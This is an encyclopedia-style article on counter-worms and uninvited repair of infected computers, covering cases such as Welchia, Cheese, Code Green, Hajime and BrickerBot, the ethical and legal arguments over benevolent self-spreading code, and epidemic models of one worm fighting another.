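# Counter-worms and uninvited repair of infected computers

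## Worms, botnets and the idea of uninvited repair

Uninvited repair is the practice of fixing, blocking or disabling other people's infected or vulnerable computers without asking the owners. Some people have done it with a program running on their own server. Others have written counter-worms, which are worms released to remove another worm or close the weakness that worm uses. Security researchers also call such programs anti-worms, white worms, predators or nematodes. The best-known cases are Welchia, which spread among Windows computers in 2003, and Hajime and BrickerBot, which targeted cameras, routers and similar devices, starting in 2016 for Hajime and 2017 for BrickerBot. More recently, people have proposed sending software agents after AI systems that act outside human control.

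Vigilante remediation means repairing, blocking or disabling other people's machines without legal authority or the owners' consent. Authorised remediation means changing machines remotely under a court order, a statute or the owner's consent. Both may use identical commands.

### How a worm gets from one machine to the next

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a user's help. A virus, as usually defined, attaches itself to a file and needs somebody to open or run it. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp and describe worms by how they find a target, how they travel to it and how they start running there.

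Most worms find targets by scanning, which means trying network addresses in order or at random to see which ones answer. A worm can also carry a list of targets that its author prepared, or read the addresses of other computers from files on the machine it has infected. A passive worm does not search and acts only when another machine contacts it.

To get in, the worm needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw or weak setting, such as a factory password, that lets an outsider take control. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, used a buffer overflow, a common type of flaw. The attacker sends more data than the program has set aside memory for, the excess spills over, and the computer runs instructions hidden in the data. Some worms arrive whole in that first message, while others send a small piece of code that fetches the rest. Blaster did this in 2003 by making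 each victim connect back to its attacker and download the worm's body. When a worm attacks a service that is always switched on, the new copy runs at once, without anyone clicking anything.

Each newly infected computer then starts scanning too, which drives the worm's growth. Indiana University's *What is the Code Red worm, and how do I remove it?* reports that Code Red infected more than 250,000 computers in nine hours on 19 July 2001. Weaver and colleagues put the eventual total at about 360,000, perhaps nearly every vulnerable server reachable from the public internet. They also estimated that a worm with a faster scanning routine could have infected as many in under fifteen minutes, which leaves very little time for anyone to write and release a cure.

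### Botnets

Many worms do more than spread. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that one operator can instruct together, and command and control is the channel the operator uses to instruct or update them. *Counter-Attacks for Cybersecurity Threats* (Hoskins, Liu and Relkuntwar, 2005), a student report on striking back at attackers, describes the usual sequence. The attacker spreads a worm or virus, and each new copy contacts a "home" machine to report that it has captured a host. The attacker can then order all the captured machines to flood one website with traffic or send fraudulent messages.

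Hoskins and colleagues argue that shutting down the home machine helps only briefly, because the hosts remain compromised and a new controller can take control of them. They think it more effective to take over the command channel and use it to neutralise the hosts. Whether that is possible depends on how carefully the malware's author built the channel. Weaver and colleagues mention Hybris, a worm that looked for new modules on public discussion groups and checked them cryptographically before running them. A stranger who found that channel could not have used it to send a cure without a way past the check.

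### Why the patch is so often missing

A patch is a software change that closes a vulnerability, and many worms appeared after a patch for the flaw they exploited was already available. Crandall, Gerhart and Hogle (2002), in *Cases Study*, date Microsoft's patch for the Code Red flaw to 18 June 2001, a month before the big outbreak. On 31 July, after the worm had been in the news for nearly two weeks, a follow-up survey by the internet measurement group CAIDA found that almost a third of the infected machines still lacked the patch.

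Neglect explains part of this, and so does caution, because a patch can break the software around it. Weaver and colleagues observe that many organisations save up several patches, test them together and install them all at once. An administrator may therefore have a reason for not patching that an outsider cannot see. Kletnieks (2003) made this point to fellow network operators in *Anybody doing a "Code Green" for 1434?*, two days after the Slammer worm struck. He asked them to imagine that somebody's helpful patch had restarted the payroll server and the server had not come back up.

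Owners of cameras and home routers seldom log in to them and may not know that an update exists. Where the weakness is a factory password, the fix is to change it.

### Sorting the cases

Two questions separate one kind of uninvited repair from another: how does the repair reach the machine, and what does it leave behind?

An uninvited repair may arrive as a self-copying worm, in which case each repaired machine searches for others and the author may be unable to recall the copies. It may also come from a central scanner, a program on machines the repairer controls that finds vulnerable devices and breaks into each one. Turning off the scanner ends the operation. A repairer who captures a botnet's command channel can reach only machines already in the botnet, but does not need to break into them again because the malware already accepts commands through that channel. Malware also often fetches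 instructions from a fixed web address. If its operators let that address lapse, whoever registers it next receives the requests and may be able to answer them.

A patch is the most lasting result of uninvited repair, although installing one may force a restart. Blocking ports (network entrances) keeps other malware out but may also lock out an owner or manufacturer who uses them for maintenance. Removing the malware alone leaves the original hole open, and Hoskins and colleagues expect machines cleaned this way to be reinfected soon. The harshest result is bricking, which damages a device's stored software so that the device stops working until someone restores or replaces it. A counter-worm also leaves a copy of itself running on a stranger's computer, at least for a while.

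| Case | How it reached the machine | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Welchia (2003) | Self-copying worm that scanned for targets | Microsoft's patch, with the Blaster worm removed; also a back door, according to Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don't work* |
| Hajime (from 2016) | Self-copying worm that scanned for targets | Several blocked ports, until the next restart; no patch |
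| BrickerBot (2017) | No self-copying; its operator attacked devices from other machines | In many cases a dead device |

BrickerBot broke into devices and damaged them, but those devices did not go on to attack others, so it was not a worm. People often group it with the worms, partly because of its name.

Weaver and Ellis assume that a white worm enters by exploiting a vulnerability. They argue that a repairer who already has legitimate access has no reason to use a worm, because an ordinary patch-management system (a small program on each computer that accepts updates from an administrator) can do the job on the machines where it is installed. That leaves counter-worms for machines whose owners have given nobody such access, which raises the problem of consent.

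### From Reaper to Code Green

The idea goes back to the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Around 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers and displayed a teasing message on each. By the usual account, his colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper to travel the same network and delete Creeper. But Creeper was an experiment, and Reaper cleaned up after it on a small network of research machines, so we can learn little from them about entering a stranger's computer during an attack.

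In 1998 Max Butler, a security specialist and FBI informant, released a worm into US military and defence networks. The worm closed a hole in BIND, a widely used program for looking up internet names. It also installed a back door on the machines it fixed, and Butler went to prison.

The Cheese worm followed in May 2001. An earlier worm called Lion had been breaking into Linux computers and leaving behind a root shell, an open command prompt with full control of the machine, for anyone who knew where to connect. Cheese looked for that shell, got in through it, deleted the configuration lines that could provide one, and began scanning for more machines. In *Cheese Worm*, a post from the Korean computer emergency team, Lee (2001) reported finding it around 14 May and quoted a note in the code in which its author claimed to have written it "to try and do some good".

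Cheese was certainly released. CERT/CC's *The "cheese" Worm* (2001), an incident note from the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded public and private reports of its probes and analysed a captured copy. The worm looks worse in this analysis than in its author's note. It sent its commands to any host that accepted a connection on the right port, whether or not Lion had infected that host. It ran under the name of an ordinary web server process, and each copy kept scanning until it was killed. The Register added that it shut down all shell processes, which would have included legitimate ones.

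Cheese also did not repair the weakness that had let the intruder in. CERT/CC's description of its actions includes no step that patches BIND, the program Lion had exploited. Jon Lewis, a system administrator who examined the code and found nothing malicious in it, called the worm a "pointless noble effort" because someone would probably hack the same machines again. CERT/CC told sites that found Cheese to look for other signs of intrusion, since its presence implied that the machine had been insecure or already compromised.

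Code Red prompted the next attempts within weeks. In August 2001, a worm called Code Red II left a back door so simple that anyone with a web browser could run commands on an infected server. Weaver and colleagues describe websites that used this back door to disable the server's web software and restart the machine. These were not worms, since nothing copied itself to other machines. Disabling the software stopped the infection but took the owner's web service offline, so an owner with customers might not have considered it a repair.

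On 1 September someone using the name Herbert HexXer posted the source code of Code Green to BugTraq, a mailing list about security flaws. Markus Kern's CRclean appeared in another post. As Hoskins and colleagues describe it, Code Green would scan the internet for servers with the Code Red vulnerability, download and install Microsoft's patch, and remove the back doors. It could therefore have entered servers that no worm had yet infected. CRclean would wait on a machine for a Code Red II probe, then enter the probing machine through its back door, remove Code Red II and install itself there. It would add no scanning traffic and would enter only machines that had just attacked it. Hoskins and colleagues still count it as a worm with serious legal and ethical problems.

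The evidence suggests that neither CRclean nor Code Green ran against Code Red on the live internet, although some accounts of this period read as though both did. Weaver and colleagues state that nobody released CRclean, and LinuxSecurity's *automatic patching*, a summary of a news article from that month, reports that Kern deliberately broke the code before posting it. The evidence is slightly less certain for Code Green, because HexXer published source code that others could assemble and run, along with a disclaimer of responsibility for any damage. Weaver and Ellis list it among the white worms that had been written, and their examples of released ones are Welchia and the Anti-Santy worm.

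Administrators were watching for it. When a new wave of web attacks began on 18 September 2001, members of a mailing list for users of the Snort intrusion detector wondered whether Code Green was loose, and Adams (2001) agreed with a colleague that the traffic looked different. The Nimda worm began spreading that day. A year later, an administrator who had seen Code Red and Nimda probes fall from 20 or 30 a day to fewer than three asked whether somebody had released an anti-worm. Dyson (2002) told him no, and said that the worms occasionally went quiet. Two mailing-list exchanges can't rule out a small trial, but these people would probably have noticed a scanning worm that had spread widely.

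### Judging a repair

Each case raises the same three questions: did it work, what did it damage, and was it lawful?

Cleaning one computer helps that computer but may make no difference to an outbreak in which thousands of others are still scanning for targets. The useful evidence is a count of infected machines before and after the repair, or records from honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to log attacks. A repairer's own count is weaker evidence, because the repairer works in secret and has an incentive to think well of the results.

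Damage includes collateral damage, meaning harm to machines, networks or people other than the intended target. Examples include Kletnieks's payroll server and the scanning traffic that slows networks for people whose computers were never infected.

Weaver and Ellis point out that infecting someone else's computer is a serious crime in most countries, even when the aim is to repair it, and that the law of the place where the computer is located applies. A worm that picks addresses at random can therefore quickly break the laws of several countries.

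## The argument over whether self-spreading code can do good

Some of the earliest worms built to be useful ran inside one building, on machines whose users had agreed to them. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where a local network joined more than 100 Alto computers. Many sat idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the spare capacity for large jobs such as drawing the frames of an animation. Each running copy of the worm sent messages to other machines until it found an idle one, then had it restart over the network and load a copy of the worm. This method could not force a busy Alto to restart. The worms also contained no code for writing to a disk, which reassured users about their files.

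One night the two researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines dead. When they restarted one, the worm took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that it could still spread but could no longer start properly. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, but the researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that told every copy to halt. It stopped the worm, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

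Other faults could make a worm grow. If a cable break separated the two halves of a two-part worm, each half treated the other as lost and recruited a replacement, so there were two worms once the cable worked again. Shoch and Hupp added error checks and a monitoring program, the "worm watcher", which could shut down a worm that grew too large. After that, they report, the worms ran flawlessly until somebody deliberately stopped them, and one ran for over a month.

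Critics have remembered the crash better than the recovery. In his 1994 University of Hamburg paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Vesselin Bontchev wrote that runaway worms forced the researchers to stop the experiments. The researchers' own account instead ends with them regaining control. Still, they had lost control on a small, uniform network with everybody's cooperation, and they regained it because they had prepared a stop message that could reach every copy.

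### Cohen's useful viruses

Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal definition, began by showing how dangerous they could be. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), he dates the idea for his first virus to 3 November 1983 and says he ran his trials with the knowledge and consent of the systems' administrators. Cohen also thought self-copying programs could do useful work. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his vision of programs that move between computers, find unused capacity and split up very large problems between them, which is close to what Xerox had tried.

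Fred Cohen proposed two modest examples of useful viruses. A compression virus would shrink the program files it infected to save disk space. A maintenance virus would spread copies of itself across a network and do chores such as deleting temporary files. It would enter a machine only if the administrator had put a particular file there as an invitation, and copies that did too little work would shut themselves down. The University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school reported much later that Cohen still believed in benevolent viruses and still gave maintenance as the example. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008), anti-malware researchers have generally reacted to the idea with distaste.

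Part of the argument was over what "virus" means. Cohen's mathematical definition covers any sequence of symbols that reproduces itself in a given computing environment. Bontchev pointed out that this includes a compiler translating its own source code, or a disk-copying program on a disk that it copies. Harmless viruses are easy to find under a definition that broad, but most users meant a program that had got into their computer when they didn't want it.

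### Bontchev's twelve objections

Bontchev asked the members of Virus-L, an online forum about viruses, why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus, and sorted their answers into twelve objections, six of them technical.

One objection to good viruses is lack of control, since an author cannot know which machines a virus will reach. It may even reach a kind of machine that did not exist when it was written. A second objection is that anti-virus programs would have to tell good viruses from bad ones. Programs that watch for any change to a file would raise the alarm for both, and users would waste as much time on the false alarm as on a real infection. A third is that every copy wastes disk space, memory and processor time. Bontchev gives the example of the Internet Worm of 1988, which had no destructive purpose but made so many copies of itself that it practically brought down a large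 part of the network.

The fourth objection is that all software has bugs, and to fix one in a virus, its author must find and replace every copy. The fifth is compatibility, because some programs check themselves and refuse to run after any alteration. Asking the user's permission doesn't necessarily help. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that needs to start an urgent program but stops to ask whether a virus may infect it when nobody is there to answer. The sixth is effectiveness, since a program that does not copy itself could do the same job without these risks.

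Four objections concern ethics and law. First, changing other people's data without permission is usually considered unethical and is illegal in many countries, even if the result is good. Second, the owner may lose copyright, ownership or support rights. Bontchev's centre once helped a lawyer with poor eyesight who relied on software that enlarged text. The supplier refused him support until he had removed a fairly harmless virus and reinstalled the program. Third, an attacker could alter a good virus to carry something harmful. Fourth, talk of good viruses gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse, and Bontchev said that some were already quoting Cohen.

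The last two objections are psychological. People lose trust in a computer when they feel that something else controls it, and most people already take "virus" to mean something malicious.

Bontchev then applied the list to real designs. The nearest thing to a counter-worm on the personal computers of the time was the "anti-virus virus", which removed other viruses. One example, Den_Zuko, replaced a virus called Brain with itself. Bontchev found that such programs failed all ten of the technical, ethical and legal tests. Cohen's maintenance virus did much better, but he still faulted it for wasting resources, because computers could already delete their own temporary files on a schedule. The invitation was also weak, because the virus checked only the file's name and an attacker could easily edit the virus to skip the check.

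### What consent and central delivery change

Bontchev thought useful self-copying programs were possible. In his design, a company publishes the program with a digital signature, which proves who made it and that nobody has altered it. An administrator who wants the program posts a signed invitation, and the nearest store of such programs sends a copy. The copy proves its identity before it installs. It then runs as a self-contained program, leaves other software alone, and accepts signed orders to update or stop.

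These rules resolve the objections about unauthorised changes and ownership, and most of the worries about recognition, compatibility and misuse. Copies are also much easier to control when they go only where somebody has asked for them. Bontchev admitted that he had no easy way to stop virus writers using such work as an excuse. He proposed avoiding the bad name by calling the program something else.

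But some of the problems come from the copying itself, even when users have agreed to it. Each new copy uses some capacity and contains any bugs in the code. The Xerox users had accepted the worm, and it still crashed their machines.

Consent also strengthens the objection about effectiveness, because, as Weaver and Ellis argued, an owner who would invite a worm could take an ordinary update instead. Bontchev agreed that few tasks need self-copying code. The best example he could find was a company that has to keep the virus scanners on thousands of PCs up to date. When a PC logs in, server software checks its scanner and offers any newer version. Users who refuse can't use the network. The software copies parts of itself to other machines, so it meets Cohen's definition of a virus, although Bontchev doubted that many people would call it one. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) credits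 Bontchev with a strong case for automatic anti-virus updating and adds that this is "pretty much how we do it now".

None of this helps with neglected machines, whose owners will not post an invitation.

### Worms for a network that has agreed

Dave Aitel, a vulnerability researcher at the security firm Immunity, thought worms could be useful even where ordinary updates were possible. *Nematodes* (Aitel, 2005) names controlled, beneficial worms after the small worms that kill crop pests. He expected internet providers, governments and large companies to run them on their own networks.

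His argument starts from the difficulty of knowing what is on a large network. Companies usually find weak machines with a central scanner, but its results are out of date as soon as it finishes, and laptops come and go between scans. Firewalls inside the network also block its scans, so administrators need a scanner in each part. This discourages them from dividing the network, even though dividing it helps to contain intruders. A nematode turns every machine it enters into a scanner that can scan the network around it.

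A company may legally attack its own computers or hire someone else to do so. A human tester can check each target first, but a worm needs some other way to determine where it is and what it may enter. A list of permitted addresses is not enough, because many private networks use the same addresses. Aitel therefore proposed that a nematode look up each target on a server that approves only machines on cleared networks. TMCnet (2006) reported that he wanted to use the network's domain name server, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, because every computer must be able to reach it. He also proposed a map of permitted routes, so that the worm could enter a given part of the network only from certain others.

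Aitel acknowledged that worms are hard to write, use a lot of bandwidth, and grow larger when given smarter ways of finding targets. They are also hard to log because their activity is spread across many machines. *Nematodes* (Naraine, 2005) quotes his promise of protection "for pennies on the dollar" and his forecast that businesses would be able to buy the technology within five years. His demonstration worm could then copy itself but did not repair anything, so the savings were a guess. In *Kill Pests, Dont Spread Them*, Seltzer (2005) accepted that Aitel had given the matter some thought, but remained largely unpersuaded.

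### Owners who have not agreed

In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), Bruce Schneier objects to worms as a method of delivery, whatever they carry. The essay first appeared in 2003 as an update of one from 2000. Good software distribution, he argues, lets people choose the options they want, adapts to each computer, makes it easy to stop or undo an installation, and tracks what is installed where. A successful worm is small, runs without the user's consent and keeps going until something halts it. Making a worm better at distributing software makes it worse at spreading, and vice versa. Aitel's design has this tradeoff, because each check that makes a nematode safer also makes it larger and adds something that can fail.

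Schneier thinks that people like the idea because it lets them skip the hard part, persuading owners to install patches. His 2008 criticism was less apt. He was responding to a news report about Microsoft research on spreading updates from computer to computer, and several readers pointed out that the research paper was about distributing information efficiently. One of them, Larry D'Anna, suggested keeping the fast delivery without the break-in by having computers pass signed patches to one another and install them only with the user's permission.

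Other readers defended forced patching. One, signing as Dave C, compared an infected server on a public network to a fire, arguing that the owner has no right to stop the fire brigade and that taking every careless owner to court would cost far too much. The argument is serious because infected computers do harm other people. But a fire brigade, unlike an anonymous worm author, has legal authority and answers for its mistakes. Another reader, Ryan, argued that a benevolent worm would enter only computers that a hostile one was going to infect anyway, but in some cases the owner might have patched the machine first.

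Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, return to the idea but propose a different way for the code to spread. They argue that the internet has no immune system. Its designers kept the network simple and left protection to the computers connected to it. A few programs dominate on those computers, so one flaw can expose millions of them at once. Many owners do not keep their devices up to date, and Madhavapeddy and colleagues expect AI to make attacks faster.

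One proposal is that every computer should check its neighbours, such as the other devices on a home network. If it finds one that is infected or vulnerable, it could cut it off, or break in and patch it before a botnet gets in. The neighbour should reach the device first, because it has only a few addresses to search and a botnet has huge ranges. The more varied the computers in a neighbourhood, the better the chance that one of them will spot a given weakness. If an old device has no patch, the others could filter its traffic or, in extreme cases, stop connecting to it.

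In the design as sketched, the computers doing the checking already have the defensive software, so a repair need not leave a copy that goes on spreading. That would make the software easier to control. Consent would still be a problem, because the repairing computer would announce what it was doing but would not wait for the other device's owner to agree.

Madhavapeddy and colleagues call their proposed repair system a thought experiment and give several reasons for caution. A computer cannot easily tell a pacemaker from a light bulb, the same kind of problem Bontchev raised with his hospital example thirty-one years earlier. Attackers might take over the repair system itself. Warnings passed between neighbouring machines could leak private information and teach an attacker how to exploit the flaw. They suggest a hierarchy of controllers and sealed warnings that only trusted machines can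 read, but they have not built the system, so nobody knows whether these measures would be enough.

### Predictions to check against real cases

Part of this dispute is about rights, and measurement cannot settle that part, because even a worm that repaired every computer perfectly would have entered without permission. The other main objections are predictions about what will happen when somebody releases a counter-worm, so real cases can support or weaken them. Mathematical models can help test the predictions about speed and traffic, and Welchia provides a large test on real networks.

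| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Copies reach networks the author did not intend, or keep running after the author wants them gone | Copies stay within their limits and stop on command or on a set date |
| Wasted resources | Scanning and downloads slow down networks, including those with no infected machines | Network operators see no noticeable extra traffic |
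| Failed repairs | Machines crash, restart at a bad moment or stay vulnerable | The number of vulnerable machines falls and stays down, with few breakages |
| Lost trust | Owners treat the counter-worm as another infection and pay to remove it | Owners learn of the repair and leave it in place |
| Misuse | Somebody else takes over the worm's code, back door or command channel | Attackers try to take it over and fail |

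## Models and simulations of one worm fighting another

The equations that epidemiologists use for disease can describe how two worms compete for machines when both exploit the same security hole. These equations are less useful for judging damage because they include the number of machines but not whether each one still works.

### One worm alone

Take a network with N vulnerable machines. S of them are still clean and B hold the hostile worm, so S + B = N. Each infected machine tries addresses at random. Let β be the number of machines it would infect in an hour if every vulnerable machine it found were clean. As the outbreak grows, more of the machines it finds already have the worm, and only a fraction S/N of its hits produce a new infection. The number of infected machines therefore grows at the rate

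dB/dt = βBS/N

The solution is an S-shaped curve, with infections growing exponentially at first and leveling off when few clean machines remain. The ratio of infected to clean machines, B/S, grows by the same factor every hour. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant compare this curve with measurements of Code Red, which have the same shape.

Shakkottai and Srikant also calculate how long defenders have. A worm needs roughly ln(N)/β to reach a large part of its population, where N is the number of vulnerable machines and β is the infection rate, so even a huge population adds little time. For Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines and a β of 1.8 per hour, this is about seven hours. For a worm like Slammer, with 85,000 machines and a β of 1.5 per minute, it is about eight minutes. Many worms spread first and attack later, and Shakkottai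 and Srikant conclude that a patching scheme is practically useless if it has not reached most machines by then.

### A counter-worm that can enter only clean machines

Now suppose a counter-worm holds G machines and spreads at the same rate β as the original worm. Equal speed is a natural starting point if the counter-worm is built from the original, as Castaneda, Sezer and Xu proposed in *WORM vs. WORM* (2004). According to Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007), in *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics*, *WORM vs. WORM* suggested modifying worms such as Code Red, Slammer and Blaster to remove the originals. The modified worm would keep part of the attack code, so it would target the same machines.

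Suppose the counter-worm cannot get into a machine that the hostile worm already holds, perhaps because the hostile worm closed the hole behind it. Then:

- dS/dt = −βS(B + G)/N
- dB/dt = βSB/N
- dG/dt = βSG/N

B and G now grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them stays constant after the counter-worm's release. If the hostile worm holds 365 machines when somebody releases ten copies of the counter-worm, it will still hold 36.5 times as many machines as the counter-worm when no clean ones are left, or 97% of the network. B never falls, because a counter-worm of this kind can protect clean machines but does not repair infected ones.

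### A counter-worm that can also enter infected machines

The ability to enter machines that the hostile worm already holds is called secondary infectivity. It changes two of the equations:

- dS/dt = −βS(B + G)/N
- dB/dt = βB(S − G)/N
- dG/dt = βG(S + B)/N

These are the equations Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy use. The hostile worm grows while clean machines (S) outnumber counter-worm machines (G), peaks when S equals G, and then declines towards zero. To prevent any growth, the counter-worm would have to start on at least as many machines as there are clean ones. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy call this condition trivial, and a repairer who could already reach that many machines would have little need for a repair that spreads itself.

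With equal speeds the system has a neat solution. G follows the single-worm curve as though the hostile worm did not exist, because every machine it does not hold is open to it. The total B + G also follows a single-worm curve, since either worm can take a clean machine and neither ever gives one back. B is therefore the gap between two identical S-shaped curves, one of which started later. Let r be the ratio of (B + G)/S to G/(S + B) at the moment of release. The peak of the hostile worm is then

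N(√r − 1)/(√r + 1)

Early in an outbreak, r is close to (B + G)/G, the number of machines running either worm divided by the number running the counter-worm.

This worked example assumes 100,000 vulnerable machines and Code Red's β of 1.8 per hour, at which a young outbreak grows about sixfold every hour. The hostile worm starts on ten machines, and after a delay somebody releases the counter-worm on ten clean machines.

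| Delay before release | Hostile machines at release | Peak of hostile worm, equal speeds | Peak if the counter-worm spreads twice as fast | Hostile machines at the end if an equally fast counter-worm cannot enter infected ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17,200 | 380 | 50,000 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 45,300 | 2,300 | 85,800 |
| 2 hours | 365 | 72,000 | 11,700 | 97,300 |
| 4 hours | 11,800 | 94,700 | 72,900 | 99,900 |

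In the two-hour case with equal speeds, the hostile worm peaks at 72,000 machines about six hours after it first appeared. The other 28,000 are split evenly between clean machines and those running the counter-worm. About three and a half hours later, the hostile worm drops below 1,000 machines. By the end the counter-worm holds every machine, but the hostile worm had infected 90% of them at some point. If the hostile worm steals passwords or wipes disks on arrival, the counter-worm comes too late to protect most owners.

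In this model, a counter-worm takes about 7.7 hours to spread from ten copies to 99,000 machines no matter when it starts. One released a week late would clean machines just as quickly, but it wouldn't prevent any infections.

Part of the delay in releasing a counter-worm is the time it takes to detect the original worm. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that defenders would have to monitor about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines to detect a worm like Code Red within about 1.4 hours. Someone must then write and test the counter-worm and decide to release it. The source code of Code Green appeared about six weeks after Code Red's big outbreak.

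### Traffic after the hostile worm is beaten

Every machine that holds either worm scans for more, so scanning traffic grows with B + G. In the equal-speed model, B + G follows the curve the hostile worm would have followed alone, from a slightly higher starting point, so the counter-worm never reduces the traffic. When the hostile worm drops below 1,000 machines in the two-hour example, more than 99,900 machines are still scanning.

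The internet's older addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so if 100,000 machines are vulnerable, a worm guessing addresses at random finds one about once in 43,000 tries. To infect 1.8 machines an hour, each copy must send about 21 probes a second. Once all 100,000 machines are infected, they send over two million probes a second between them until something stops them, such as a built-in end date. A counter-worm that spreads twice as fast by probing twice as often would produce twice as much traffic.

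CRclean, which was to enter only machines that had probed it, would have avoided this. In the equations, the counter-worm (G) then spreads only when the hostile worm (B) probes a machine it holds, at the rate βGB/N. The number of clean machines, S, falls only through infection by the hostile worm, so S multiplied by G stays constant. With ten initial copies of the counter-worm and roughly 100,000 clean machines, the hostile worm always peaks near 98,000 machines, whether the delay is zero or four hours. Scanning then dies away along with the hostile worm, but only after nearly every machine has been infected.

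Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007), in *Encounter-based worms*, model the same kind of counter-worm, which removes the hostile worm but does not protect clean machines. They report infection totals and peaks at least ten times higher than with a counter-worm that does both, although the hostile worm took only about twice as long to disappear. A tenfold gap is possible only if the counter-worm starts with a big advantage, because when the two worms start equal, even the counter-worm that does both lets about 31% of machines become infected at some point.

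### Speed, servers and shared patches

If the counter-worm is released after two hours, doubling its speed cuts the peak number of infected computers from 72,000 to 11,700. But the faster counter-worm released after four hours does no better than one only as fast as the worm released after two.

If a counter-worm spreads at half the hostile worm's speed, the hostile worm reaches about 91,500 machines even when both are released at the same moment. This case matters more for real designs, because a counter-worm that downloads a patch and checks each target will usually be the slower of the two. The figure quantifies Schneier's objection that safe distribution conflicts with fast spreading.

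Shakkottai and Srikant compare two ways of distributing a patch. In one, a fixed number of servers supply it. In the other, each patched machine passes it on, which they treat as a model of either a patching worm or an ordinary file-sharing network. They assume that the patch is available while few machines are infected, and that it removes the worm and prevents reinfection.

Distributing the patch from servers works poorly in the Code Red example. Even if a server hands out 300 patches in the time an infected machine takes to infect one other, the worm reaches about 200,000 machines in seven hours and takes about 25 hours to clear. If machines share the patch and it spreads twice as fast as the worm, the peak is of the order of 1,000 machines and the outbreak ends in about five hours. The peak grows with the square root of N when the patch has that speed advantage, and in proportion to N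 when it has none. Defenders can also gain the advantage by slowing the worm, for example by limiting how quickly computers can open new connections.

The model is good evidence that patches can spread quickly from machine to machine, but it doesn't support breaking into computers to deliver them. The machines in the model belong to people who subscribe to a patch provider, which sends each of them a short notice when a patch is ready. The benefit comes from machines passing the patch on, which they can do with their owners' agreement.

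Other researchers compared counter-worms with passive defences, which block or slow traffic without changing the machines. Shakkottai and Srikant describe one numerical comparison with content filtering, which recognises a worm's messages and drops them. Filtering matched patching worms only when it covered 89% of hosts, which favours the counter-worm where filters cover fewer. But a filter can limit an outbreak without entering anybody's computer or adding a second worm's traffic.

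### When machines do not mix evenly

The models so far assume that every machine is equally likely to contact every other. This is reasonable for a worm that guesses addresses, but poor for one that spreads over Bluetooth between phones, which must come within range of each other. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy studied networks of this kind, where devices pass messages on when their users meet.

The equations agreed well with simulations of 1,000 devices that met at random. The size of the outbreak depended on how many machines each worm held at the start. Raising the rate at which devices met sped up both worms together, so the outbreak ran faster but infected the same share of machines. Both the peak and the total number of infections rose linearly with the delay in releasing the counter-worm, until the hostile worm had reached every machine. Infections in the worked example rise in much the same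 way before levelling off.

They then used records of real users, taking 1,000 of the 5,000 most active devices in 62 days of wireless network logs from the University of Southern California in spring 2006. They counted two devices as having met if both were connected to the same access point at the same time. Meetings were uneven, with the top 20% of users accounting for 72% of all encounters and 70% of users meeting fewer than a fifth of the others. Students also returned to campus in batches at the start of the semester, so new vulnerable machines kept arriving.

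The broad trends held on these traces, but the predicted sizes were far off. When the counter-worm started in the group with more contacts, the total time that machines spent infected was almost a hundred times lower than when the hostile worm started there. Even then, it was much higher than the model with even mixing had predicted. The better-connected group had also arrived days earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from having more contacts and how much from a head start. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy recommend making machines immune early and starting a counter-worm with well-connected users. Early immunity worked well when the counter-worm was slow and late, but made little difference to infections when it was fast and early.

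In the even-mixing simulations, raising the share of machines immune to the hostile worm from 20% to 80% reduced the proportion of the remaining machines that became infected far more than any increase in willingness to pass the counter-worm along did. The simplest way to make machines immune is ordinary patching before an outbreak.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2017) argue in *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch* that earlier models of patches spreading from machine to machine partly or wholly ignored the shape of the network. They add that these models let infection and patching rates grow in proportion to the number of carriers, whereas real rates flatten out. They consider assessments based on these models highly doubtful.

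Large networks are impractical to model exactly. Each machine can be vulnerable, infected or patched, so ten machines have 59,049 possible combined states, and each extra machine triples the number. Yang and colleagues therefore use approximations, with a pair of equations for each machine that takes its connections into account. In their model, a new virus can also make an old patch useless, so that a patched machine becomes vulnerable again. The model then has four possible outcomes: the virus and the patch both die out, only the virus survives, only the patch survives, or the two coexist indefinitely. In the simpler equations above, a counter-worm that can enter infected machines always wins, because it never loses a machine.

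### A worm with a limited life

A worm can also lose a machine when the machine restarts. Mirai, the malware behind large attacks in 2016, spread through cameras, routers and similar devices by trying easily guessed passwords. It stayed in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it, but the weak password remained and the device could soon be infected again. Hajime closed the ports that Mirai used, but it also stayed on the device.

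Yamaguchi (2020), in *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets*, simulated the worms Mirai and Hajime on a grid of 25 devices, where each device could infect only its neighbours. The model was a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens, in this case the devices and the worms, move between places when set conditions hold. Each run began with one device infected by Mirai, and some runs also began with one, two or three devices infected by Hajime.

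Without Hajime, and with infected devices restarting after a delay of four steps, Mirai ended up on an average of 92.7% of devices. Mirai's share was 46.3% when Hajime started on one device, 30.6% when it started on two, and 23.6% when it started on three. The frozen-ratio rule predicts almost the same results: a half, a third and a quarter. This simulated Hajime could not enter a device that Mirai held, and it kept the share of devices it gained at the start.

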